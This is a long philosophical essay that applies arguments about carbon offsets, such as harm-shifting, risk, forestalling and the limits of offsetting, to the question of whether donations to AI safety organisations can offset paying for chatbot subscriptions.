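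Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give regularly, expects them to choose the organisations that they sincerely believe will do the most good. Its *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* says that members shouldn't count gifts made for other reasons, such as a personal connection to a charity. It doesn't mention offsets, but under this rule a member who wants to offset a ChatGPT subscription has to give money beyond the pledge. A gift to MIRI made only because of the subscription doesn't count towards the pledge, while a gift made because the member thinks MIRI is the best place for the money can count, but the member already owed it.

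A buyer also can't count the same donation against two harms. Deigan considers a bystander who puts two one-pound weights on the scale and takes one off. Removing that weight would be enough to offset adding either one, but not both. A subscriber who pays for ChatGPT and Claude has to offset both subscriptions, and can't count the same $240 donation against each.

A speaker in the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) argued that past or future efforts to help others can make some harmful acts permissible. The speaker reasoned that it would take great sacrifice to use every chance to help people or avoid harming them, and that morality doesn't require that much. On this view, giving more to charity might entitle someone to more Sunday drives, even if the charity does nothing about carbon emissions.

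This view fits the common feeling that a person who has given away a large part of their income shouldn't have to agonise over $20 a month. On this view, Dickens probably wouldn't need to give the extra $240, because what he has already given up for others excuses him, whether or not his donations made AI safer. By that standard, $240 from someone on a modest income counts for more than $240 from a millionaire, even though it buys the same amount of safety work.

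## Whether the people put at risk are the people protected

Premise 4 is harder to defend if a subscription kills one person and the donation saves another. The calculations so far add up expected harm regardless of who bears it, so the death and the life saved cancel out. Most people would reject this, because they think they owe it to each person not to harm them, and that protecting a stranger doesn't make up for hurting a neighbour. Philosophers disagree about whether carbon offsets have this flaw, and much of their argument also applies to AI.

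### Four kinds of offset

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson classify offsets by who benefits and how. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches the brick before it lands, he has prevented the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, helps around her house and gives her some money, he has compensated her. He could instead donate to Steel Toes International, an imaginary charity that protects bricklayers' feet. Gemma would still have a broken foot, but the donation would be an on-target offset because it would help other people avoid a similar injury. A donation to UNICEF would be off-target because it would help different people with different problems.

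John and colleagues argue that, on standard non-consequentialist theories, only harm prevention can make it permissible to drop the brick. Hiroki owes it to Gemma to pay her hospital bills, but paying them doesn't mean he did nothing wrong, and donating to Steel Toes does even less for her. They still see some reason to choose Steel Toes over UNICEF, because people who cause a particular harm ought to show that they oppose it.

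Meat offsets are on-target at best, because they help different animals from the ones harmed. Carbon offsets look more like catching the brick. On his blog Vacchablogga, Foerster compares them to repairing a car's faulty brakes before driving it, which removes the danger before anyone gets hurt. John and colleagues quote two other philosophers who held this view, John Broome and William MacAskill. Broome wrote in 2012, "If you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions." Baras, who rejects this view, points out that it would let an average American emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt, for $210.

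### How an offset moves storms

Chaotic weather, which Broome himself later stressed, is a problem for this view because an offset can move storms just as a drive can. John and colleagues cite the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who found that small differences in large weather patterns double in about three days, and differences in the position of single clouds double in hours or less. A flight over the Atlantic in May starts one chain of changes, and new trees in the Congo Basin in June start another that doesn't reverse the first. Decades later, storms and droughts strike at different times and places than they would have if the traveller had stayed at home and planted nothing.

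Elson illustrates this with an invented example, in which one traveller's choice decides which of three people a tornado hits:

| The traveller's choice | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | Safe | Tornado | Safe |
| Fly without offsetting | Tornado | Safe | Tornado |
| Fly and offset | Tornado | Safe | Safe |

The offset brings the number of tornadoes back down to one. But Jessica would have been safe if the traveller had stayed at home, and nobody can compensate her because nobody will ever know that she is the victim. John and colleagues conclude that most carbon offsets are on-target, like a donation to fire safety from an arsonist who has burned down a family's house. A factory can still prevent the harm by filtering the carbon out of its own chimney, but individuals can rarely do anything similar. According to Elson, Broome no longer holds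 his 2012 view.

In *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, Stefánsson argues that offsetting can't satisfy a duty not to harm people, because we owe that duty to each person separately. His argument depends on the claims that an emission might cause a harmful storm, that offsetting it has no chance of preventing that storm but might prevent a different one, and that the two storms would hit different people. He allows an exception. If you are about to go for a Sunday drive, and you pay a neighbour who is about to drive the same route in a similar car to stay at home, the gas you add and the gas you prevent are nearly the same, so any harm you prevent is probably the harm you would have caused.

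Stefánsson thinks the money spent on offsetting would do more good elsewhere. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that an offset which removes only some of the risks to particular people still meets some of our duties to them, and that this gives us more reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

### Harm and risk

Another defence of offsets judges them by the risks people impose, regardless of who gets hurt. Suppose one of 100 names will be drawn from a bag to decide who suffers some harm, and someone shakes the bag just before the draw. The shake has a 99% chance of changing who is harmed, but each person's chance of being harmed is one in 100 both before and after it. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, conclude that shaking the bag imposes no risk because it changes nobody's prospect, meaning the possible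 outcomes a person faces and the probability of each.

They make the same point with an example about a river. People in an upstream town go boating, and their motorboats release a toxin that may poison people downstream.

- Meg takes out her motorboat and runs an extractor that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds.
- Peg goes rowing. She adds no toxin, but her oars stir the water and may change who swallows it.
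- Greg takes his motorboat out on the same river as Meg, but runs his extractor in a different river.

Meg and Peg may both change who gets ill, but neither makes anyone more likely to get ill. Greg makes people on one river more likely to get ill and people on the other less likely. It is hard to see how he could justify this to the people on the first river.

The probabilities that matter depend on the evidence a person ought to have. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if a ballistics expert who knew the exact angle could have predicted the bullet would miss everyone. Similarly, a traveller who offsets a flight has no reason to expect the flight to harm one particular person rather than another.

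Stefánsson thinks offsetters are like Greg, because the benefits of an offset will often predictably come at a different time and place from the harms of the emission. Barry and Cullity reply that even if an offsetter can be almost certain that someone will come to harm who otherwise would not, it doesn't follow that anyone in particular now faces a higher risk. Even pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so eventually changes who has an accident, but nobody calls that reckless.

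Elson quotes a later example from Stefánsson and Willners in which two bags each hold one ball for every person in the world, plus some blanks. The person whose ball comes out of the first bag is harmed, and the person whose ball comes out of the second benefits. Stefánsson and Willners see a strong moral reason not to draw from both bags. Elson disagrees, because everyone has a ball in both bags and could reasonably accept the draw.

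Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, objects that a cautious person might refuse the trade, since a risk of harm can matter more than an equal chance of a benefit. That would be a good reason to refuse a bet for money, but the benefit of a carbon offset is a lower chance of the same kind of harm. Even a cautious person therefore has no reason to object if each person's total risk stays the same.

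He also thinks that not emitting is the natural default, and that not knowing the victims makes matters worse because we can't compensate them. Elson (2024), in a reply with the same title, *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms*, answers that everything we do, even lying in bed, changes whom the weather harms. We can control roughly how much harm we add, but there is no original distribution of storms to preserve. This seems right to me, so the chaos argument alone doesn't show that carbon offsets are wrong. If it were unjust to shift harms unpredictably, buying a bicycle would be unjust too, because manufacturing it also changes whom the weather harms.

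### The mercenary and the gun

John and colleagues think that judging people only by risk excuses too much. In their counterexample, a repressive government hires a mercenary, Carolina, to kill civilians. She fires almost straight up, so her bullets will land in a crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She doesn't know who will put it on, so as far as she can tell, the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. Nobody's prospects are worse, but she has clearly done something wrong.

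Barry and Cullity could reply that Carolina does wrong by trying to kill people, regardless of the total risk. They claim only that someone who offsets fully and in time is not reckless or negligent, and accept that the conduct may be wrong for other reasons.

That reply doesn't work against Hill's example in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, because the shooter isn't trying to kill anyone. He fires recklessly near a crowd out of curiosity about a new gun. The gun has a switch that dissolves other people's bullets in the air, and he leaves it on just long enough to save one person for every person he kills. Hill thinks this is plainly wrong, and that boating with an extractor is wrong for the same reason. In his version of the river case, each boat trip causes one expected cancer death, and the boater could have run the extractor and had fun some other way.

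Hill thinks his lifetime carbon emissions are permissible even without an offset. Avoiding them would mean giving up much of what matters in his life, and by one estimate they shorten other people's lives by six months in total. On this view, whether someone may subscribe to ChatGPT depends mostly on how large the risk is and how much the person would lose by cancelling, and little on whether they donate.

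The shooting case is convincing because the risk is enormous and easy to avoid. It is weaker evidence about tiny risks. A subscription may pose only a tiny risk, which many people would excuse even without a donation.

### When the offset comes late

Barry and Cullity's defence works only if people buy enough offsets at the right times. Offsets usually come after the emissions, so for a while there is more greenhouse gas in the air than there would have been. This shifts risk from people who live later to people who live earlier, which makes the offsetter more like Greg.

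They estimate how much this matters, starting from Broome's figure that one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life in total from the people affected. That figure assumes the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If offsets lag a year behind emissions on average, each tonne does harm for about one year instead of 1,000, so the expected loss falls to a thousandth of six months, or about four hours. For comparison, they calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20 alone.

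But an offset that relies on growing trees has a lag much longer than a year, because trees absorb carbon over decades or even centuries, as Mintz-Woo points out. With an average lag of 30 years, the same method gives about 130 hours, more than the figure for driving. Elson accepts that an offset that raises risk before 2070 and lowers it afterwards could be unjust to people who live earlier. He adds that refusing to fly doesn't cut emissions immediately either, since an airline has to notice the missing passenger and respond. Mintz-Woo replies that airlines now adjust their prices almost at once, so a flight causes harm long before trees can offset it.

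### Paying Ned to stay at home

The exchange so far has been about offsets that take gas out of the air, such as planting trees. Barry and Cullity (2021) call this sequestering, and distinguish it from forestalling, which means stopping someone else from adding to the hazard, for example by giving a household a cleaner stove.

Suppose Ned is about to take his motorboat out on the river, where it would release a toxin. A neighbour pays him to cancel, then goes out in her own boat and releases the same amount. People downstream are no worse off than if she had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think her trip is still wrong.

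If the neighbour had done nothing, Ned would have polluted the river, so her trip adds no risk compared with doing nothing. Barry and Cullity say that we must also compare her trip with a river that neither of them pollutes, which they call the attributional baseline. Compared with that, she has added a full boatload of toxin, so she gets no credit for stopping Ned.

They use a different baseline for a boater whom the people downstream have already hired to clean the river. He can't offset his boat trip with that cleaning, because he already owed it to them. Likewise, a subscriber can't offset their spending with a donation they had already promised.

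The attributional baseline would rule out many of the cheapest carbon offsets. Elson paid £14.61 to offset a return flight from London to Montreal through a scheme that typically installs efficient stoves. Planting trees in the UK would have cost him £59.40. Stefánsson's exception, paying a neighbour not to drive, is the offset most likely to protect the same people the emissions put at risk. Under the baseline, Barry and Cullity give no credit for it either, because it is forestalling.

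Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, thinks they are partly right. He agrees that if nobody has invented an extractor, nobody may go boating, and that a boater can't get around this by taking advantage of Ned's plan to do wrong. But he thinks forestalling should get some credit. He imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin, enough to cause ten expected cancer deaths. A boat trip adds 100 units. The boater can extract 100 units for $100, pay Ned $50 to cancel a trip that would add another 100, or pay Ned the $50 and spend another $50 extracting 50 units.

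| The boater's offset | Cost | Toxin left in the river | Permissible for Barry and Cullity? | Permissible for Berkey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units | Yes | No |
| Pay Ned | $50 | 1,100 units | No | No |
| Pay Ned and extract 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units | No | Yes |

Doing both is no worse for the boater than extracting alone, and it prevents half an expected death. People downstream would obviously prefer it, so Berkey thinks a theory that permits extracting alone but forbids doing both must be wrong.

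Under his alternative, you must spend at least what it would cost to offset your whole risk by sequestering, because other people's plans to do wrong shouldn't make it cheaper for you to impose risks. You must use that money in whatever way reduces the total risk most, which can include paying people like Ned. Berkey applies this to carbon offsets, which are cheap partly because so few people buy them. If most people are wrong not to offset their luxury emissions, he argues, those who do offset should pay what it would cost if everyone did, which would be far more than offset sellers now charge.

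### AI and the shared river

None of these philosophers discusses AI safety donations, so applying their arguments here is a new step. AI offsets do better than meat offsets on who bears the risk, because a risk of human extinction falls on everyone. If a subscription makes each person slightly more likely to die in an AI catastrophe, and a donation makes each person less likely to die by the same amount, then nobody's prospects are worse. The buyer is like Meg, who runs her boat and her extractor in the same river. The buyer also shares the risk, unlike a rich traveller whose emissions mostly harm poorer people in other countries.

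The argument from chaotic weather also has much less force here. Stefánsson's fourth claim was that the storm a driver causes and the storm an offset prevents would hit different people. Extinction would kill everyone, whatever caused it, so buying a subscription and donating can change its probability but can't shift the harm from one person to another.

This also weakens the comparison with the mercenary, whose vest saves one civilian while her bullets kill another. When the risk is extinction, the subscription endangers the same people the donation protects. The buyer isn't sacrificing them for someone else, though they might still complain that nobody asked them.

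If the subscriber's money helps build the system that kills everyone, a donation that would have stopped some other disaster prevents nothing. At best, the donation restores people's prospects to what they were before the subscription, so it counts as preventing harm only for someone who, like Barry and Cullity, judges actions by risk.

Many of the harms people fear from AI are less severe than extinction and would affect some people more than others. A call-centre worker who loses a job to a chatbot gains nothing from research on controlling rogue AI. A terrorist who used AI to make a dangerous virus might kill millions of people in one region and none in another. A subscriber who worries mainly about unemployment and gives to Redwood Research is like Greg, who cleans a different river from the one he pollutes. To protect the people they put at risk, the subscriber would have to donate to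 something that helps displaced workers.

### Which donations count as sequestering

Carbon dioxide can be removed from the air, but no donation can take back a model that a company has already trained, and no one sells a way to reverse the acceleration of AI development. Advocacy for limits on AI companies looks like the case of paying Ned, because it works by stopping those companies from doing things they would otherwise do.

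One important difference is that Ned's neighbour takes his place on the river, whereas a campaign such as PauseAI's would hold back the same companies that the subscriber pays. A law that delayed every large training run by a day would also delay the run that the subscriber's $20 helped to fund. To that extent, the donor is catching the brick. But the subscriber's share of any training run is tiny, so nearly all the good the campaign does is forestalling.

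On a strict reading of Barry and Cullity, donating to PauseAI would therefore earn almost no credit, even if the campaign worked, because we would have to compare the subscriber's conduct with a world in which the companies had never planned the dangerous work that the campaign stopped. This seems too strict, for the reason Berkey gives. If advocacy is the cheapest way to make everyone safer, the people in danger would want the subscriber to fund it.

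Safety research is harder to classify. It is like leaving the toxin in the river and giving the people downstream a water filter. If the filter works, each of them is as safe as if the subscriber had removed the toxin, and the subscriber hasn't had to stop anyone else from doing wrong. So research can pass Barry and Cullity's test, which depends on people's chances of being harmed, not on how much toxin is in the water.

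Deigan is stricter, requiring an offset to reduce the same harm that the original act increased, by reducing the same quantity that makes the harm worse. In one of his examples, someone adds 10 milligrams of poison to a well, along with an enzyme that neutralises at least that much. Adding the enzyme counts as an offset because the harm depends on how much active poison the well contains.

Whether research is like the enzyme depends on why acceleration is dangerous. If the danger is that AI will arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe, the risk depends on how much safety work is still unfinished when it arrives. A subscription adds to the unfinished work by bringing that date forward, and research reduces it. But if the harm is that society has less time to adjust to new technology, research on controlling models doesn't reduce that harm.

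Deigan adds that an offset must reduce the same aspect of the harm that the action increased. Suppose his shock machine has one scale for the shock's strength and another for its duration, and a bystander moves a weight from the first to the second, making the shock weaker but longer. Deigan thinks this is wrong unless the victim agrees, even if the shock is no worse overall.

Acceleration may bring a catastrophe forward as well as make it more likely, and research that makes it less likely does not delay it. If a subscription brought AI forward by a tenth of a second, which is far too high an estimate, everyone alive would lose a tenth of a second of life in any catastrophe that happened anyway. Across eight billion people, that is about 25 years. On Deigan's view, research that lowered the chance of catastrophe would not make up for this loss, but advocacy that delayed AI by a tenth of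 a second would. I think this is too strict for risks, since a person who is less likely to die has usually gained much more than a tenth of a second. Still, it is a reason to prefer advocacy as an offset for acceleration, which is the opposite of what Barry and Cullity's rule favors.

Under Berkey's rule, if research counts as sequestering, a subscriber must spend at least what it would cost to offset through research, though advocacy may be the best way to spend the money. Suppose that $100 of research would offset a year's subscription, and that $20 of lobbying would do the same. The subscriber should then spend $100, and may give all of it to lobbying if that reduces the risk most. If research doesn't count as sequestering, the subscriber is like a boater on a river where no extractors exist, and no donation would be enough.

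Berkey's point about prices also affects the size of the donation. If undoing the AI industry's harm would take 100 times the current safety budget, the earlier estimate with diminishing returns puts the offset for a $20 monthly plan at about $7 a year. That figure is low because so few people pay for safety work. At the average cost of undoing all the harm, the same plan would need about $148 a year. Berkey's reasoning supports a donation closer to $148, since the low price is available only because other customers don't offset. But he was writing about people who take advantage of wrongdoing, and most ChatGPT subscribers don't believe they are endangering anyone. They may be mistaken without being to blame, so it is less clear that a donor who benefits from the low price is exploiting anything.

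### The companies' own choices

Meg pollutes the river herself, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI, whose managers decide whether to spend the money on chips, advertising or safety research. Someone might say that the managers are responsible for any danger, so the subscriber has nothing to offset.

The same could be said of much ordinary carbon offsetting. Barry and Cullity note that lorries and ships carry food to the shop before anyone buys it, so a shopper does harm only by encouraging future deliveries. Elson says that when our actions cause climate harm, they almost always do so through other people's responses. An airline that loses a passenger may cancel a route, or it may cut its prices and fill the seat.

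The benefit of a donation also depends on other people's choices. A gift to GovAI makes nobody safer until its researchers write something useful and a government acts on it. A subscriber who discounts the harm of a payment because it depends on OpenAI's managers should also discount the benefit of a donation because it depends on legislators. The two discounts need not be equal, but discounting only the harm would make the donation seem to offset more than it does.

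The more serious problem is that all these choices make the risks hard to estimate. Meg can measure how much toxin her boat releases and how much her extractor removes, and carbon offsetters can at least compare tonnes. Barry and Cullity's defence requires evidence that the whole set of actions leaves nobody's prospect worse, and a subscriber has very little such evidence. Someone on a $20 plan who donates $240 a year can reasonably hope to restore everyone's prospects, while someone who donates $1.48 is relying on the most favourable late-2026 estimate.

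### People alive now and later generations

Barry and Cullity could treat a one-year lag as trivial because carbon dioxide does its harm over 1,000 years. But if a subscription raises the risk of an AI catastrophe evenly over five years, and the donation takes a year to have any effect, about a fifth of the added risk is never offset.

Acceleration may also help some people while it endangers others. Suppose faster development brings both new medical cures and the danger of extinction forward by a year. A terminally ill person with a few months to live might gain decades from a cure and risks losing only those months. A healthy child gains little from getting the cure a year sooner and risks a whole lifetime. Because the same acceleration can improve the patient's prospects and worsen the child's, the subscriber is more like Greg than like Meg.

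If advocacy delayed AI by as much as the subscription hastened it, the patient and the child would both be back where they started. Research might do better, because if it lowered the chance of extinction enough to protect the child, the patient would keep the improved chance of a cure and nobody would be worse off. One subscription has a tiny effect on all of this, but the comparison matters for deciding what kind of work to fund.

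People not yet born have little to gain from AI arriving slightly sooner, and they will never exist if humanity dies out. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing would harm them, since it is odd to say that someone who never lives has lost anything. Counting them would make extinction much worse, but it wouldn't change the size of the offset if the subscription and the donation both affect the chance of extinction, because the harm of the payment and the benefit of the donation would grow by the same proportion.

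The offset would change if a subscription made extinction slightly more likely and the donation funded a campaign that only postponed it, without making it any less likely. People alive today would get some extra time as compensation for the added risk, but the generations who would have lived after them would get almost nothing.

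## Whether some wrongs cannot be bought off

Almost nobody believes that a donation can make up for murder. But if a donation can make it acceptable to buy something harmful, a larger one ought to be able to make up for something much worse. Anyone who accepts premise 4 therefore has to explain why a donation can make up for a $20 payment to OpenAI but not for murder. John and colleagues, who sort offsets into four kinds by whom they help, argue that no explanation works. They conclude that protecting one person can't make up for harming another, even when the harm is as small as that from one passenger's share of a flight.

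### Indulgences and infidelity

Critics of carbon offsets often compare them to the indulgences of the medieval Catholic Church. The University of Sydney (2024) repeats a 2007 version of the comparison by Kevin Smith of Carbon Trade Watch. In his telling, pardoners sold their surplus good deeds to sinners, who could keep sinning and still escape time in Purgatory.

In Catholic teaching, an indulgence reduces the punishment a sinner still faces after God has forgiven the sin. Forgiveness normally requires repentance and confession. An indulgence does not forgive the sin or give permission to sin again. People earned indulgences through prayers, pilgrimages and good works, including gifts to hospitals. By the late Middle Ages, some sellers ignored the need for repentance and treated indulgences as a way to raise money, which Martin Luther attacked. In 1567 Pope Pius V banned any link between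 indulgences and payments, though the Church still grants indulgences.

Offsets resemble the abuse of indulgences more than the doctrine behind them. Under the doctrine, an indulgence only reduced the penalty for a sin, while the buyer of an offset hopes it will make the act permissible. But an indulgence did nothing for the sinner's victims, whereas giving to GovAI is meant to make people safer. In *The Morality of Carbon Offsets for Luxury Emissions*, Broadhead and Placani (2021) give much the same answer to the philosopher Robert Goodin, who criticised "environmental indulgences" in 1994. They argue that a carbon offset isn't a fee for permission to pollute, because the money pays for undoing the pollution.

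The joke website Cheatneutral made the case against offsets more memorably. London Indymedia (2007) reports that it opened on Valentine's Day 2007 and offered to offset infidelity for the price of a condom. Environmental Defense Fund's *Cheat Offsetting?* (2007) quotes the site's explanation that cheating adds to the heartbreak in the atmosphere, which Cheatneutral neutralises by paying someone else to stay faithful. Cheatneutral also told customers to look first for ways to cheat less.

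The joke about offsetting infidelity works because a betrayed partner cares about the promise one particular person broke, not the total amount of heartbreak in the world. Foerster thinks such comparisons are unfair to carbon offsets because he believes offsets prevent the harm, though chaotic weather makes that doubtful. A ChatGPT subscriber hasn't broken a promise, but the people in danger might still think that nobody may gamble with their lives, whatever the gambler gives to charity.

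### Marvin and Nikita

John and colleagues compare a traveller with an arsonist. Nikita wants to fly from London to Thailand for a holiday. She worries about the harm her emissions will do, so she pays for trees that will absorb at least as much greenhouse gas. Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in poor countries safer from fire, which prevents at least as many deaths.

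Nikita and Marvin both harm some people and protect others from a similar harm, and both donate to make the harmful act permissible. John and colleagues assume that Nikita's flight would be wrong without the trees. If the trees make it permissible, we need to know why Marvin's donation doesn't make his act permissible too.

The obvious difference is the size of the harm. The paper puts the expected harm of Nikita's flight at 0.0009 deaths this century, but its own inputs give a higher figure. A round trip of 19,063 kilometres, at one tonne of carbon dioxide per 3,077 kilometres, emits about 6.2 tonnes. At 0.000226 deaths per tonne, that is 0.0014 expected deaths, or about a one in 700 chance of causing one. Roughly 4,300 such flights would match Marvin's six victims.

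The correction doesn't affect the argument, but it allows a comparison with an AI subscription. In the earlier illustration, a year on a $20 plan had between a one in four million and a one in 4,000 chance of causing a death. Even the higher figure amounts to less than a fifth of the harm from Nikita's flight. If an offset can excuse her holiday, it should also excuse a chatbot subscription, unless something other than the amount of harm matters.

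### Five principles that can't all be true

Besides making the comparison, John and colleagues list five principles, each of which most people would accept, and prove that at least one is false.

| Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Minimal Offsetting | At least one wrong act becomes permissible if the person also protects other people from a similar harm. |
| No Extreme Offsets | Some acts are so bad that no offset could make them permissible. |
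| Non-Arbitrariness | If an offset can make one act permissible, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse. |
| Transitivity | If arson is at least as bad as assault, and assault is at least as bad as theft, then arson is at least as bad as theft. |
| Deontic Density | Wrong acts come in every degree of seriousness, with no large gaps. |

The proof takes four steps:

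1. Start with a wrong act that an offset can make permissible. If Minimal Offsetting is true, there is at least one.
2. Line up a series of wrong acts that begins with this one and ends with something as terrible as Marvin's arson, each only slightly worse than the one before. Deontic Density supplies the acts, and Transitivity keeps them in order.
3. By Non-Arbitrariness, some offset works for the second act because one works for the first. The same reasoning carries over to the third act, the fourth, and so on to the end.
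4. So some offset would make Marvin's arson permissible, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

The paper words Deontic Density slightly too weakly for its proof. It requires only that there is always another act between two that differ noticeably. Suppose we score seriousness from 0 to 10, and acts exist at every level up to 4 and every level above 5, with none in between. This meets the requirement, since between an act at 4 and one at 5.2 there is another at 5.1, but no series of small steps crosses the gap from 4 to 5. John and colleagues say in a footnote that they need there to be no unintuitively large gaps, and the proof works on that reading.

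### The cost of giving up each principle

Anyone who rejects No Extreme Offsets has to accept that Marvin could permissibly burn the family to death if he gave away enough money. John and colleagues think no moral theory with that implication is tenable.

*Ethics Offsets* (Alexander, 2015), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, tries to find out exactly what is wrong with offsetting a murder. It approves of offsetting in simple cases, such as a traveller whose donation cleans up twice the carbon their flight emits. It then describes a millionaire who wants to kill someone he dislikes and offset the murder by giving $334,000 to global health charities. At the time, about $3,340 given to such charities saved a life on average, so his donation would save at least one even if that estimate were out by a factor of 100. He could also pay for more police officers to make up for the police time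 the murder wastes, and pay the neighbours' taxes to compensate them for their fear.

Alexander's best remaining objection was that the killer breaks a rule that protects everyone, and that less careful people might follow his example. Even this seemed weak to Alexander, since the killer could keep quiet, and people who want to commit murder don't need offsets to do it.

Giving up Non-Arbitrariness means accepting a sharp cut-off. Perhaps donating $10,000 to a workplace safety campaign would make up for breaking a colleague's arm, but donating millions wouldn't make up for a very slightly worse break. Transitivity is even harder to doubt. Philosophers have found puzzles in which one outcome seems better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, but John and colleagues see no such puzzles about how seriously wrong an act is.

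Deontic Density looks like the easiest to reject, because we sort wrongs into separate categories. The law treats a killing by someone who meant to cause severe injury as worse than a reckless one. John and colleagues reply that the worst reckless killings are probably as bad as the mildest intentional ones. And even if murder were in its own category, people could still risk committing it.

A series of acts can run from giving someone a paper cut to murder. The acts in between are probably harmless but have a growing chance of being murder, first one in a million, then two in a million, and so on. If they get steadily worse as the chance rises, they fill the gap in seriousness between a paper cut and murder. Otherwise, at some exact probability, a tiny extra risk must make the act far worse, which is hard to believe. This is the paper's most important step for AI, because a worried subscriber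 fears adding a small chance of many deaths.

John and colleagues give up Minimal Offsetting. They admit that this condemns everyone who flies and relies on offsets, but think it less strange than it sounds. Nobody thinks you may punch a colleague if you then give a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. Carbon offsets may seem different only because the victims are anonymous, and many are poor or not yet born.

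They still think Nikita may well have a duty to pay for the trees once she has flown. They suspect that this duty explains why offsets seem to work, because people notice that she ought to donate and mistake this for the idea that she did nothing wrong if she donates. Ordinary compensation, such as paying for Gemma's broken foot, has the same structure.

Compensation normally has to go to the victim, though. John and colleagues mention an exception from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which two wrongdoers may have to help each other's victims because each can do that more easily than help their own. A donor to PauseAI has no such arrangement with anyone.

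### A softer cut-off

Non-Arbitrariness seems weaker than John and colleagues allow, as one of their own examples shows. To defend Deontic Density, they point out that most people would permit killing one person if it were the only way to save enough others. Suppose the minimum is a million. Then killing one to save 999,999 is wrong, and a single life makes the difference between a permissible act and a wrong one. We can accept that sharp line because the act just below it is only barely wrong.

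A defender of offsets could say the same. A donation makes up completely for a very minor wrong. Even the best offset leaves a slightly worse act barely wrong, and offsets leave more of the wrong in place as acts get more serious. In Marvin's case, the donation hardly reduces the wrong. There would still be an exact point where offsets stop making up completely for the wrong, but the change at that point would be small.

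On this view, some offsets can still work if we accept one fairly harmless cut-off. But the view doesn't establish which side of the cut-off a subscriber is on.

### Drawing the line by the kind of act

Askell, one of the paper's three authors, used to think that whether a wrong could be offset depended on how serious it was. *Can we offset immorality?* allows that we may at best offset trivial wrongs. The worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and making up for it is the best thing the person would do. A society that accepted serious wrongs in exchange for payment would be terrible to live in, and people who get used to offsetting their wrongs will probably do more harm than people who try to avoid them. Askell found these reasons convincing but was uneasy that they all depend on facts about the world, and might permit an atrocity if those facts were different.

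Alexander replied that the seriousness of a wrong doesn't determine whether it can be offset. A power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year does far more harm than spitting in a stranger's face. Yet he can't imagine anyone objecting to the plant if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere, whereas paying to prevent someone else's spitting doesn't excuse your own.

*Axiology, Morality, Law* (Alexander, 2017) distinguishes three things to explain why only some wrongs can be offset. Axiology is the study of what makes the world better or worse. Morality turns axiology's endless demands into rules that ordinary people can follow and that let them trust each other, and law turns some of those into rules a state can enforce. For example, a world without alcohol might be better, but morality only requires people to drink carefully, and the law bans drink-driving. Alexander concludes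 that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". On this view, cleaning up elsewhere is enough to offset emissions, because they make the world worse without breaking any shared rule. Murder and spitting can't be offset because they break rules that hold a community together.

This view gives the verdicts most people want, and it is also compatible with the proof. Alexander thinks good rules often have arbitrary boundaries, such as legal age limits, because clear lines are easier to follow than gradual ones. He can therefore accept a sharp cut-off between the risks people may offset and those they may not. But if Nikita's flight breaks no moral rule, it wasn't wrong, and she didn't need to offset it with trees. Likewise, if paying for ChatGPT breaks no moral rule, it isn't wrong to pay for it and donate nothing.

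A rule may also be missing for bad reasons. Future generations can't object to our emissions, and animals can't object to how we treat them, so we shouldn't conclude much from the lack of a shared rule protecting them. ChatGPT is only about four years old, and a society may need longer to decide whether paying for it is acceptable. Alexander recognised a version of this problem with meat. Activists are trying to establish a rule against eating it, and someone who eats meat and donates may be undermining them. People who boycott OpenAI could make the same complaint about subscribers who donate.

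Broadhead and Placani draw a similar line without relying on social rules. Following the philosopher Julia Driver, they distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as treating a person with contempt, from acts that are wrong only because of the harm they cause. They place flying for pleasure in the second group, so an offset that counteracts the harm before it happens removes the objection. They accept that staying at home is better, and that a carbon offset does nothing for people under the flight path who develop asthma. They also assume that the offset works. Paying for Claude seems to be the same kind of act as flying, but a donor to AI safety work has much less reason than a buyer of good carbon credits to assume that the offset works.

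Elson thinks it matters whether anyone could know who will suffer. He imagines learning that the air conditioner above one student's seat is about to explode, but being unable to warn the class. If he got William to swap seats with that student, he would be singling William out, and William could call it unjust. But if nobody knew which seat was dangerous, shuffling the students would wrong no one, just like shaking the bag of names. Marvin chose a house with a family in it, while Nikita has no idea whom her flight might hurt.

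A series of cases with rising risk poses a problem for all of these distinctions. Suppose Marvin owns a button that has some chance of setting fire to a randomly chosen house, and he presses it for fun. He has no particular victims in mind and feels no contempt for anyone. If the chance is one in a million, pressing the button seems rather like taking a flight, and if it is 99%, it seems like arson. The kind of act is the same throughout, but surely at some level of risk a donation can no longer offset it.

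Chan and Crummett (2019), in *Moral Indulgences*, use another test. They call a person morally indulgent if he does something that would otherwise be wrong but makes up for it with a good act that goes beyond duty and does more good than the bad act did harm. They think it seems permissible to buy a large carbon offset after polluting more than your fair share, but not to murder one person and separately save two. They explain the difference by universalizability, the idea in Kantian and some other theories that an act is permissible only if everyone could act on the same principle. The air would improve if all heavy polluters more than cleaned up after themselves, but nobody would be safe if people could make up for murder by saving others.

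Alexander worried that meat offsets would fail such a test. If everyone ate meat and paid for advertisements urging others to stop, there would be nobody left to persuade. He answered with a rule that people must either be vegetarian or be 90% sure of converting at least two others. Once the advertisements stopped working, paying for more of them would no longer meet the second condition.

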